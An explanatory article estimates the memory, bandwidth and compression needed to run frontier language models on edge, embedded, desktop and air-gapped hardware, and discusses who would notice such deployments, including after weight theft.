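# Could frontier AI models run unnoticed on edge, embedded and isolated hardware?

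## What does a model need in order to run?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code and other output by doing arithmetic on a very large set of learned numbers. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run theirs in data centers for business and engineering reasons, and customers reach them over the internet. But a trained model is a file, and anyone who has the file and a machine with enough memory can run it, even under a desk or without a network connection. Anyone who wants to regulate these models or keep them secure therefore needs to know how much hardware a frontier model requires and who would find out if one were running somewhere unexpected.

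The learned numbers are the model's weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training is the process that sets them: the developer's computers show the network examples and adjust the weights, over and over. Inference is what happens afterwards, when someone runs the finished model to get output. It leaves the weights as they were, needs far less hardware than training, and requires no contact with the developer. (Engineers state a model's size in parameters, a term that covers the weights and a few other learned numbers. For questions of size the two words are interchangeable.)

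Models process text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Each pass through the network produces one token, which the software adds to the text before the next pass. A 300-word answer therefore takes roughly 400 passes.

Developers publish the weights of an open-weight model for download, but keep the weights of a closed-weight model and sell access to it. The two kinds of weights are not physically different, so a closed-weight file would run just as well on somebody else's computer, given software that matches the model's design.

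### Memory

A machine has to hold the weights in memory to run the model at a useful speed. The space they take follows from how many there are and how many bits each one occupies, with eight bits to the byte:

*memory for weights (bytes) = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8*

A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB for its weights at 16 bits each. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy, and reduces the same model to 35 GB at 4 bits. Real files are somewhat larger because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors for small groups of weights. For example, one 80-billion-parameter coding model should take 40 GB at 4 bits, but Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that a version for home use took 48.2 GB of storage, or about 4.8 bits per weight, and 51 GB of memory.

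The weights are a fixed cost. On top of them comes working memory that grows with the text. To choose the next token the model draws on all the earlier ones, and the software keeps intermediate results for each of them so as not to compute them again. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, since every layer of the network saves two lists of numbers per token, a "key" and a "value". Its size is:

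*cache (bytes) = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number*

A "head" here is one of several parallel units in a layer that draw on the earlier text. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) calculates the cache size for Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. Newer designs use less memory per token. Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open-weight model, keeps a full cache in only 16 of its 64 layers, and *Minima-KV* (2026) gives its cache size as 65,536 bytes per token, a fifth of the Llama figure. The cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text, so a machine with barely enough memory for a model's weights can run it on short texts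 but fail on long ones.

### Speed

Fitting the model in memory settles whether it runs well at all. How fast it writes depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read its memory. To produce one token, an ordinary model has to bring every one of its weights from memory into the processor once. That gives a ceiling for a single user:

*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

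Ha, Rhee and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAIC*, point out that reading the full contents of a memory chip that holds 36 GB and delivers 1,000 GB per second takes 0.036 seconds. A model that filled the chip could therefore write at most about 28 tokens per second. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, do the same calculation for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which takes up 4 GB. The limit is 19 tokens per second on a flagship phone with a memory bandwidth of 77 GB per second, and 838 on an NVIDIA H100, a data-center accelerator (a chip for AI arithmetic). A faster processor with the same memory would not raise either limit.

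The reason is that the processor does little work with each weight. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the processor does about one operation for each byte it reads from memory. By Singh's figures, an H100 could do 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so more than 99 percent of its arithmetic capacity sits idle when it generates text for one person.

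Arithmetic speed, rather than memory bandwidth, limits how fast a model reads a long prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the processor can fetch a weight once and apply it to every token before fetching the next. With a thousand-token prompt, it performs a thousand operations for each byte it fetches. On an H100 at 16 bits, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at around 300 tokens. In tests in *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026), a gaming card running a 4-billion-parameter model read a prompt of 8,192 tokens in about 0.32 seconds, or some 25,700 tokens per second, but wrote only about 155 tokens per second. A machine with decent bandwidth and weak arithmetic can write at a comfortable pace but take a long time to read a long document before it starts.

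Data centers process requests from many customers together, so they can fetch each weight from memory once and use it for all of those requests. A person using a machine alone cannot share fetches with other users, which is one reason small installations use their hardware less efficiently than large ones.

Real systems fall short of the ceiling, partly because the processor has to read the cache as well as the weights. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* includes the cache in the bytes read and still finds text generation running at 75 percent of the limit on the gaming card and 67 percent on a newer data-center chip. *RUBATO* (2026) also assumes 75 percent for its practical estimates, and notes that the calculation holds only if each pass yields one token. Some software produces more than one by having the model guess several tokens ahead and then checking the guesses together in one pass.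 With models of about 2 billion parameters, *BitMTP* (2026) reports speeds 1.9 to 2 times higher on an older gaming card, and more than 3 times higher in one test on a small embedded board. Actual speed can therefore be two or three times what the simple division predicts, or lower by a smaller factor, but the estimate is still close enough to separate plausible machines from hopeless ones.

A model can also run on a machine that lacks the memory to hold it, because the software can leave part of the model on the storage drive and fetch that part for every token. *LazyWeights* (2026) gives the time per token as the usual reading time plus the number of bytes on the drive divided by the drive's speed. Drives are so much slower than memory that the second term makes up most of the total. When Ha and colleagues simulated desktop AI computers, output dropped to fewer than 10 tokens per second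 once the drive was used. They call that impractical for real use, but it would be tolerable for someone willing to leave a job running overnight.

### Mixture of experts

The model described so far is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Most frontier models now use a mixture of experts instead. Much of each layer is split into many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active.

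A mixture-of-experts model must keep all its experts in memory because the next token may use any of them, as Patel and Singh note. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, which take up 562.5 GB in the 4-bit format that Ha and colleagues assume. But the processor reads only the 32 billion active parameters for each token, about 18 GB in that format, so the machine needs only as much memory bandwidth as it would for a 32-billion-parameter model.

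Measurements support this, though the speedup is smaller than the parameter counts would suggest. *BaseRT* (2026) compares two models of nearly the same total size at 4 bits on a laptop-class Apple chip. The mixture-of-experts model, with 26 billion parameters and about 4 billion active, generated 85 tokens per second, while the dense model, with 27 billion, generated 18. *Libtt* (2026) reports a similar comparison on Tenstorrent chips, with 104 tokens per second for a 30-billion-parameter model with 3 billion active and 23 for a dense model with 32 billion. The mixture-of-experts model was between four and five times as fast in both cases, whereas the active parameters alone would predict roughly seven and eleven times. Choosing experts and reading the cache take time that does not shrink with the active parameters.

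Reading only some of the experts also helps mainly when the model serves one user at a time. The tokens in a long prompt, or in many users' requests processed together, use most of the experts between them, so the processor has to read most of the model. The advantage is therefore greater on a small machine with one user than on a busy server, provided the small machine has enough memory to hold the model.

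### A 30-billion-parameter model on a gaming card

One example pairs a dense model of 30 billion parameters with NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers. NVIDIA lists the card with 32 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second.

At 16 bits each, the weights need 30 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 60 GB, about 28 GB more than fits in memory. The device would have to read the excess from a drive for every token, which would take nearly three seconds at 10 GB per second (a round number for illustration).

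At 4 bits per weight, the weights take up 15 GB, which limits the card to 1,792 ÷ 15, or about 119 tokens per second. At 75 percent of that limit, it would generate around 90 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read. At 4.8 bits per weight, as in Raschka's example, the file grows to 18 GB and the limit drops to about 100 tokens per second. The 15 GB version leaves 17 GB for working memory. Before other overheads, that is enough for about 50,000 tokens with a cache like Llama-3-70B's, or about 260,000 with one like Qwen3.6-27B's.

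Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B is one model of this size, a dense model with 30.7 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *From RTX to Spark* describes speed tests of the Gemma 4 family at 4 bits on this card. More memory alone does not make the model run as fast as it does on the card. According to Jetson AI Lab's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model generates 8.8 tokens per second on a robotics module with 128 GB of memory, four times as much as the gaming card.

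### Edge, embedded and isolated hardware

Edge hardware means computers at or near the place where people use the results, from phones up to a small server in a back office. At the low end of this range, *Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026) tested single-board computers for possible use in drones, industrial plant and satellite ground stations. The boards had 4 to 8 GB of main memory and cost between about $100 and $450. They ran models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters at 0.14 to 13 tokens per second.

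Embedded hardware is a computer built into another product, such as a car, a robot or an industrial machine. The product's owner may never think of it as a computer.

Isolated, or air-gapped, hardware has no connection to outside networks. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* defines the term strictly, to mean that the machine cannot connect to other computers by cable or radio and that people carry data to it on removable media such as a USB drive. A model's weights can be carried over the same way, and inference needs no connection, so the model works there as it would anywhere else. Most reasons for running a model on isolated hardware are ordinary. For example, Ha and colleagues mention companies that do not want to send confidential material to an outside cloud.

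The categories overlap. A drone's computer is both edge and embedded hardware, and it is also isolated when the drone loses its radio link, though not strictly air-gapped.

### How weights arrive, and who might not notice

Weights can get onto such a machine in three ways. Someone can lawfully download an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues observe that the developer cannot recall the weights once they are released. The developer of a closed-weight model can also license a copy to a customer and install it on the customer's own hardware. Finally, someone can steal the weights, either from the developer or from a customer who holds a licensed copy.

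Whether the model then runs "unnoticed" depends on who might notice. Whether the owner of the weights notices depends mostly on how the operator obtained them. A company that publishes its weights has no general right to know who runs them and does not expect to. A company that licenses a copy knows where it should be, but may know very little about what it does there. After a theft, the company may not even know that a second copy exists.

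The owner of the machine is usually the person running the model, and so already knows about it. But an employee or an intruder may run a model on a company's servers, and a product may arrive with a model already inside it. A government knows only what the law requires others to report and what its own agencies find out, which may be nothing for a lawfully downloaded model on a privately owned computer.

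Noticing can also be partial. Someone can know that a copy of the model exists but not which machine holds it, or know which machine holds it but not whether the model is running or what it is producing.

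## How large are frontier models, and how far can they be compressed?

The largest models whose sizes are public have 30 to 100 times as many parameters as the one in the gaming-card example. All of them are open-weight, because publishing a model's weights reveals how many parameters it has.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for a model released in July 2026, gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Nearly every layer has 896 experts, from which the router picks 16 for each token, plus two that every token uses. The download takes up about 1.56 TB. (Some users quote 1.42 TB, which is the same size in binary units.)

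Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is no larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* again lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that the company made it by training K3 further, with about 104 billion parameters active as before. K3.1 Pro nevertheless performs better in Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions, where it scores 5.1 percent above the average model, compared with 0.9 percent for K3. A machine big enough to run K3 in July could therefore run a better model in November with no new hardware.

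Two smaller models came out in the autumn. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Mistral has since published the weights. Amazon released Ergo on December 1. TrustList's *Ergo*, an entry in a software directory, lists 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and downloads of 2.22 TB at 16 bits, 1.17 TB at 8 bits and 626 GB at 4 bits.

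| Model | Parameters | Active | Size at about 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.56 TB (download) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.4 TB (calculated) |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 626 GB (download) |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 500 GB (calculated) |

Open-weight models, at least, have grown since the research group Epoch AI thought that frontier models had become smaller. According to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, the largest Chinese models before Moonshot's K3 had 1.6 trillion parameters, and a rival company, MiniMax, was already working on one with 2.7 trillion.

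### Closed models

The leading closed-weight developers do not disclose parameter counts. Outsiders can estimate them from a developer's prices and its model's speed, but they have to guess the developer's profit margin, how many requests it processes together and how many bits it uses per weight.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can learn a general method for solving equations, but it can't work out the year an obscure museum was founded, so it has to store that fact. *Physics of Language Models* found, in experiments with controlled sets of facts, that models can store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model that knows a great many obscure facts must therefore have many parameters.

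Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Six "landmark" models of increasing size set the tiers: a question belongs to a landmark's tier if that model answers it correctly and the next smaller one does not. The seventh tier holds questions that defeat all six. Li then gave the test to open-weight models of known size and fitted a line:

*accuracy = slope × log₁₀(parameters) + constant*

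In the current version, each tenfold increase in model size adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Li uses this line to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy.

The first version, from April 2026, used 89 open-weight models and estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval of 3.2 to 29 trillion. Two outside researchers reran the code and found two problems. In the paper's scoring method, wrong answers lost points and could take a model's score in a tier below zero, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero. Small models guess a lot on hard questions, so this raised their scores, flattened the line and inflated the estimates for the largest models. The second problem was that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, often because several people or places shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered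 the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion.

The two researchers also had little confidence in their own estimate. Li replied that other combinations of scoring rules and calibration models gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and agreed that giving any single figure would not be honest.

Li's revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 doubtful questions and uses 93 open-weight models. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters (1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2 trillion). These estimates are better but still weak. Above a trillion parameters, the line Li uses to relate scores to size is based on only two open-weight models. Letting a model reason before it answers can also change its score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, gained 17.3 points with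 reasoning, which corresponds to a twelvefold difference in size on Li's line even though the weights were the same.

Refusals distort the results too. Li estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has 892 billion parameters and Opus 4.8 has 236 billion, and attributes the lower figure to the later model declining to answer more often. A wrong answer also does not prove that the model has not stored the fact. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts in its tests but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them directly.

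GPT-5.5 probably has a few trillion parameters, but one trillion or fifteen trillion would not be very surprising. At 4 bits per parameter, a model within Li's interval would take up between 0.75 and 7.5 TB. K3 falls within that range and is a reasonable stand-in for a closed frontier model. Li's table does not include newer closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

Another of Li's findings held up under every check the outside researchers made. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored only 0.13 percentage points higher per month on questions about obscure facts than older ones of the same size, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that depends more on reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. Developers have found ways to make small models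 more skilled, apparently without increasing the number of facts they can store.

### Quantization after training

Anyone who has a model's weights can quantize them. Quantization software divides the weights into small blocks, chooses a scale for each block and rounds every weight to the nearest value the format allows. K3 and the smallest Ergo download use the MXFP4 format, in which each block has 32 weights. Each weight can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 times the block's scale, positive or negative.

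Suppose the scale is 0.125. A weight of 0.37 is 2.96 times the scale, which rounds to 3 and gives 0.375, almost the original value. A weight of 0.61 is 4.88 times the scale. The nearest permitted value is 4, which gives 0.5, an error of 18 percent. The permitted values are further apart for large weights than for small ones. Each weight takes 4 bits, and every 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, so the average is 4.25 bits per weight.

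More careful methods run sample text through the model to see which weights affect the output most. They then round those weights less coarsely, or adjust the weights not yet rounded to offset earlier rounding errors. Many files also mix precisions. K3 stores its experts in MXFP4 and the parts that every token uses at 16 bits, for an average of about 4.5 bits per weight.

Reducing Ergo's weights from 16 bits to 4 makes its download 3.5 times smaller, but it also introduces small errors into every layer's output, which are passed on to the next layer. At 8 bits the loss seems to be slight, at least for knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* found that models still held 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 8-bit quantization. Using fewer bits makes the errors larger, and some developers now prepare their models for 4-bit quantization during training.

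### Training at low precision

Moonshot trained K3 with rounded weights starting with supervised fine-tuning, the stage when a model learns from example answers. The software keeps a precise copy of the weights, uses a rounded version for each computation, and applies the corrections to the precise copy. This gradually produces weights that still work after rounding.

K3's published test scores were therefore measured at 4 bits, and someone who runs the official download loses no performance relative to them. Someone shrinking a 16-bit model can hope to make it three or four times smaller before the damage becomes serious, but Moonshot has already made that reduction with K3.

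On Moonshot AI's discussion page for K3, one user put the minimum at 35 NVIDIA H100s, which would be right if the model used 8 bits per weight. Another pointed out that the model is natively 4-bit and that 21 or 22 might be enough. The same discussion shows that eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 accelerators can't hold the model in memory, because their combined 1,536 GB is slightly less than the size of the download and leaves no space for the cache.

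### Below four bits

WASTE is an open-source program for running K3 on a laptop, which its developers announced on Moonshot AI's discussion pages. It compresses the experts' weights to 3 bits each. It handles weights in groups of eight, because rounding each one separately to one of eight values would be crude. It compares each group with 256 stored patterns and records the number of the closest one, which takes 8 bits. It then does the same for the remaining error with a second set of 256 patterns, and for the error still left with a third. The three numbers take 24 bits for eight weights, or 3 bits per weight.

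The converted file is about 1.05 TB, a third smaller than the download. By the developers' measure, the error in the expert weights is 19.4 percent; it would be 15.2 percent if WASTE stored them at 4 bits.

The developers also report that the program's output agrees with a reference implementation to within a few parts in a million. This checks only the program's arithmetic, because the reference must have used the same compressed weights. Otherwise, the 19 percent errors in the weights would have made the outputs differ far more. Neither figure measures how well the 3-bit K3 writes code or follows a long argument.

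Leaving out the third set of patterns would reduce K3 to 2 bits per weight, or about 700 GB. The converter has that option, but WASTE's developers describe making 2 bits safe as future work.

Ternary formats go further and allow each weight only three values: minus one, zero and plus one, times a scale. This simplifies the arithmetic, because multiplying by one of these values means adding a number, subtracting it or skipping it. A ternary weight takes 1.58 bits, which would make K3 about 550 GB. At one bit per weight, it would be 350 GB. These sizes leave out the scales and any layers at higher precision, so real files would be larger.

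There are two ways to make a ternary model. One is to round the weights of a finished model. This leaves only three possible values, so the errors are large and the most sensitive layers usually have to stay at higher precision. The other is to train the model with ternary weights from the start, so that it learns to work within that limit. This can produce a much better model for its size, but it requires a new training run, so someone who only has a copy of K3 cannot get the same result by converting the file.

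The amount of knowledge a model stores also limits how far it can be compressed without loss. A weight with three possible values carries at most 1.58 bits of information, so a model filled to an estimated capacity of 2 bits per parameter would lose at least a fifth of its knowledge in a ternary format, and at least half at 1 bit. Real models may not be full, in which case they would lose less. Other estimates of capacity range from 1.4 to 3.6 bits per parameter. If the highest estimate is right, a full model would lose some facts even at 3 bits.

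### Long tasks

Most tests of compressed models use short questions, which can hide a loss that matters in long tasks. If a task takes 200 steps and one bad step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of such tasks. If compression lowers its per-step accuracy to 99 percent, it finishes 13 percent. A short test would show a drop of half a percentage point, which is easily mistaken for random variation. Real agents can notice a mistake and go back, so the true effect is probably smaller, but a model that makes more mistakes may also be worse at noticing them.

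Models that score similarly on short tests can differ widely on long ones. In results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public coding test, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Kimi scores 13.1 and Fable 72.6. This gap is a good reason to distrust a claim that a 2-bit copy is "as good as the original" when the evidence comes from short coding problems, even though compression did not cause the gap.

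### Removing experts

A mixture-of-experts model can also be compressed by deleting some of its experts. The usual method is to run sample text through the model, record how often the router selects each expert and how much that expert contributes, and delete the least important ones. The router then selects from the remaining experts.

Removing experts could save a lot of space, because they make up about 97 percent of WASTE's converted K3 file. Removing half of them would cut the official download to roughly 0.8 TB. The model would not generate text any faster when run from memory, because each token would still use 16 experts per layer.

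What the model loses depends on the sample text. If the sample is all English-language programming, the procedure may delete experts that matter for Thai or for contract law, and a programming test will not reveal it. Facts are especially at risk. Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters predict its factual recall better than its active parameters do, which suggests that the facts are spread across all the experts. (The advantage is modest: in the first version, predictions of size from total parameters were typically off by a factor of 1.49, and predictions from active parameters by 1.69.)

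For someone who wants a model for one purpose, that may be a good trade. Removing experts can also be combined with quantization. Half of K3's experts at 2 bits per weight would take up about 350 GB, a quarter of what all of them take up at 4 bits. But each step does further damage to the model, and testing one step alone reveals little about their combined effect.

### Streaming experts from storage

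Streaming leaves the model whole and keeps most of it on a drive. If all of K3's active parameters are stored at 4.25 bits each, the processor needs 104 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8, or about 55 GB, for each token. If none of that were kept in memory, a drive that delivers 7 GB per second would take about eight seconds to supply it. At that rate, a 300-word answer would take nearly an hour.

WASTE does better because about half of K3's active parameters are the same for every token. WASTE keeps these parameters in memory, where they take up 27 GB at the program's lower precision, and fetches only the experts the router picks. At 3 bits, those experts come to about 17 GB per token. The remaining memory holds recently used experts in case the next token needs them.

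On a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory, the developers measured 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second, or about three seconds per token. Reading the drive took more than half of that time, and the drive was already near its limit of almost 13 GB per second. Storing the experts at 4 bits would have raised the amount read to 22.6 GB per token. With the file on an external USB drive, each token took 13 seconds.

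A 300-word answer takes about 20 minutes at the laptop's speed. But K3 always reasons at length before it answers, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than eight hours. TrustList reports that Amazon serves Ergo at over 400 tokens per second, roughly 1,200 times the laptop's speed.

Long prompts are a worse problem. WASTE reads a prompt in batches of up to 64 tokens to reduce fetching, but it still processes only 0.47 tokens per second. A prompt of 20,000 tokens, which is modest for an agent working through a company's code, would take about twelve hours to process before the answer began.

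More memory should help, since more experts can stay in it between tokens. A review of the program's code, which a user had Qwen3.6-27B write, gives an estimate of 0.8 to 1.2 tokens per second for a desktop machine with 128 GB, but the speed still needs to be measured. The gain is limited unless the whole model fits in memory. In a smaller Kimi model with 48 billion parameters, about a third of the experts used for one token were needed again for the next, and the developers expect less reuse in a model like K3, which has many small experts.

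Streaming worked better with that smaller model. Limited to 8 GB of memory, WASTE ran it from a 19 GB file at 8.9 tokens per second, a comfortable speed for conversation.

Streaming does not itself reduce accuracy, because the processor does the same arithmetic wherever the weights come from. WASTE's version of K3 loses accuracy only because its weights were converted to 3 bits. With a frontier model, the method can currently produce a few answers a day on a computer that fits in a backpack, which suits users who have short prompts and can wait.

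### Compression and distillation

Quantization rounds K3's weights and pruning removes some of them, so either one produces a compressed copy of K3. A distilled model has different weights. To make one, a developer trains a smaller network to imitate the larger model, either by copying its answers or by matching the probabilities it gives to each possible next token.

People often confuse a distilled model with the full one, partly because it may carry its teacher's name. WASTE's developers made a point of saying that theirs was the full K3 and not "a smaller model using the Kimi name". Someone who reports running a frontier model on a phone may mean either kind, so it helps to ask which.

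Compressing a model requires its weights, and the model can shrink only so far before it stops working. Distillation can produce a model of any size, and it doesn't require the teacher's weights because the student can be trained on answers bought through the ordinary paid service. Others may therefore imitate a model even if its developer guards the weights perfectly. But distillation requires a training run, and the student's capacity is limited by its size. According to Li's results, the student may acquire much of the teacher's skill but will store only about as many obscure facts as any other model with the same number of parameters.

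A developer that suspects theft would want to know whether a model is a compressed copy, which means that someone has the weights, or a distilled model, which may have been made by someone who was only a customer. Li describes a test that might help tell them apart. It counts how often two models give the same wrong answer to obscure questions that both get wrong. Models that share weights do so on 30 to 55 percent of such questions, while the median for models from different companies is zero.

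The test is far from conclusive. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which come from different companies, gave the same wrong answer on 38 percent of the 21 questions that both got wrong. Li suggests that the pair needs a closer look but does not rule out an innocent explanation. Heavy compression could also change some of a model's wrong answers, which would weaken its match with the original.

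## Which machines outside data centers could hold a frontier model?

K3's official download takes up 1.56 TB, and versions reduced to about 2 bits per weight still need 700 to 800 GB. Most laptops have 16 or 32 GB of memory, so only a small minority of the world's computers could hold K3, though some of those are quite ordinary machines. The table gives a current example from each class of machine, with two for large desktop machines.

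| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Largest model at 4 bits | 4 billion | 30 billion | K3 (2.8 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-board computer (Jetson Orin Nano Super) | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | up to 25 W | 11 billion | yes | no | no |
| Flagship phone | 12 GB | 77 GB/s | about 5 W | 17 billion | yes | no | no |
| PC with a gaming card (RTX 5090) | 32 GB on the card | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W for the card | 45 billion | yes | yes | no |
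| Desktop with unified memory (Mac Studio, M5 Ultra) | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 480 W | 730 billion | yes | yes | no |
| Desktop with a data-center chip (DGX Station) | 748 GB in two pools | 7,100 and 396 GB/s | 1,600 W | 1.1 trillion | yes | yes | no |
| Robotics module (Jetson Thor) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | up to 130 W | 180 billion | yes | yes | no |
| Ordinary server, two processors | 2,304 GB | 1,229 GB/s | 640 W for the processors | 3.3 trillion | yes | yes | yes |
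| Server with eight accelerators (DGX B300) | 2,304 GB | 64,000 GB/s | about 14 kW | 3.3 trillion | yes | yes | yes |

The column for the largest model assumes 4.5 bits per weight and leaves a fifth of the memory for the cache and other software, which gives about 1.4 billion parameters per gigabyte. The figure for the phone is generous, because the operating system and other apps need several gigabytes. A "no" means that the model does not fit in memory. It could still be streamed from a drive, but this would be very slow.

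### Single-board computers and phones

Renney and colleagues tested four small devices. They ran each model at 4 bits, asked it why the sky is blue and stopped the answer at 100 tokens. They repeated each test five times and measured the power the whole device drew.

The Jetson Orin Nano was the fastest, generating 6.3 tokens per second with a 3-billion-parameter model and 9 to 13 with smaller ones. It used its graphics processor and drew 12 to 13 W. The M5Stack module, 54 mm square and 13 mm thick, generated 2 to 3 tokens per second on about 1.4 W. A Raspberry Pi 5 with an add-on accelerator generated 1 to 6 tokens per second on 6 W. Without the accelerator, the Pi drew 11 W and never reached one token per second.

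That last result looks too low. A 1.5-billion-parameter model takes up about 0.85 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, and the Pi can read its memory at about 17 GB per second, so the limit should be near 20 tokens per second, but the Pi reached only 0.3. The Jetson also reached only about a ninth of its limit with the 3-billion-parameter model, partly because Renney and colleagues include the wait before the first token when they calculate speed. Better software could probably make all these boards faster.

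A board's fixed memory limits the size of the model it can hold. A board with 8 GB can hold a model of about 11 billion parameters, and it would take nearly 200 such boards to hold K3's weights. The boards would also have to exchange data at every layer for every token.

Phones have only slightly more memory, but they have a lot of storage for their size. The developer Willison (2026) describes a demonstration in which an iPhone ran a Chinese model with 397 billion parameters at 0.6 tokens per second by streaming its experts from storage. The same approach would not work for K3 on current phones. A phone with 2 TB of storage has space for the 3-bit file, but the parameters that K3 uses for every token take up 27 GB in that version, more than twice the phone's memory.

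Heat is also a problem for phones. Renney and colleagues cite earlier tests on mobile devices in which overheating and memory bandwidth limited long runs. A phone that runs a model quickly for one short answer may slow down considerably over half an hour of reasoning.

### PCs with a gaming card

A gaming card handles a 30-billion-parameter model well, as the earlier example showed, but a PC can hold a larger model than its card can alone. With a mixture-of-experts model, the software puts the parts that every token uses on the card and leaves the experts in the PC's ordinary memory, where the main processor (the CPU) does their share of the arithmetic. A desktop PC with 256 GB of ordinary memory could hold a model of about 350 billion parameters this way.

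This arrangement is slow because ordinary PC memory delivers roughly 90 GB per second, a twentieth of what the card's own memory delivers. Copying an expert to the card to do the arithmetic there does not help with a single token, since the copying takes longer than the calculation. It can help with a long prompt, because many tokens can share one copy.

*Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) presents a system that makes this choice while the model is running. For each expert, it counts the waiting tokens and compares the measured time for the CPU to process them with the time to copy the expert to the graphics card and run it there. The system outperformed other methods at every graphics memory size tested.

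Other programs on the PC also compete for its processor and memory. *Automated Tensor Scheduling for Hybrid CPU-GPU LLM Inference on Consumer Devices* (2026) points out that this changing load materially affects speed and that most systems for splitting mixture-of-experts models ignore it. A model will therefore run faster in benchmarks on an otherwise idle machine than on a PC that someone is using for work.

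### Desktop machines with large memory

The largest desktop machines have far more memory for AI than a gaming PC. In a Mac Studio, the CPU and graphics processor share one pool of memory, which Apple calls unified memory. For the version with the M5 Ultra chip, the specifications in Apple's *Mac Studio* list up to 512 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 1.2 TB per second and a maximum continuous power of 480 W. The machine weighs 3.6 kg and is less than 20 cm wide.

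A single Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory still cannot run the largest open-weight models. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* gives its size at 4 bits as about 493 GB. That leaves too little of the 512 GB for working memory, and Apple's machine learning team says the model cannot fit on one machine. Meta's instructions call for two Macs with 512 GB or four with 256 GB. Mistral Large 4, at about 500 GB, would have the same problem.

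NVIDIA's DGX Station has more memory, with 748 GB listed in NVIDIA's specification. Of this, 252 GB is attached to the graphics processor, at 7.1 TB per second, and 496 GB is attached to the CPU, at a much slower 396 GB per second. Supermicro (2026), which sells a version of the machine, advertises it for models of up to 1 trillion parameters.

The slower pool determines how fast such a model runs. Amazon's Ergo takes up 626 GB at 4 bits, of which about 31 GB is active for each token. If the fast pool holds 40 percent of the model and the router picks experts evenly, the machine must read nearly 19 GB per token from the slow pool. That takes about 0.047 seconds and limits the machine to around 20 tokens per second. It could exceed 200 tokens per second if the whole model fit in the fast pool. Even with the model split, software can raise the speed above 20 tokens per second by keeping the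 most heavily used parts in the fast pool.

K3 is too large even for two linked DGX Stations, which together have 1,496 GB of memory, 64 GB less than the official download. It might have just fit on the original design. According to ServeTheHome, NVIDIA's 2025 specification gave each machine's graphics processor 288 GB, but the company cut this to 252 GB shortly before launch. Two machines with the original amount would have had 1,568 GB in total, enough for the weights but with almost no room for the cache.

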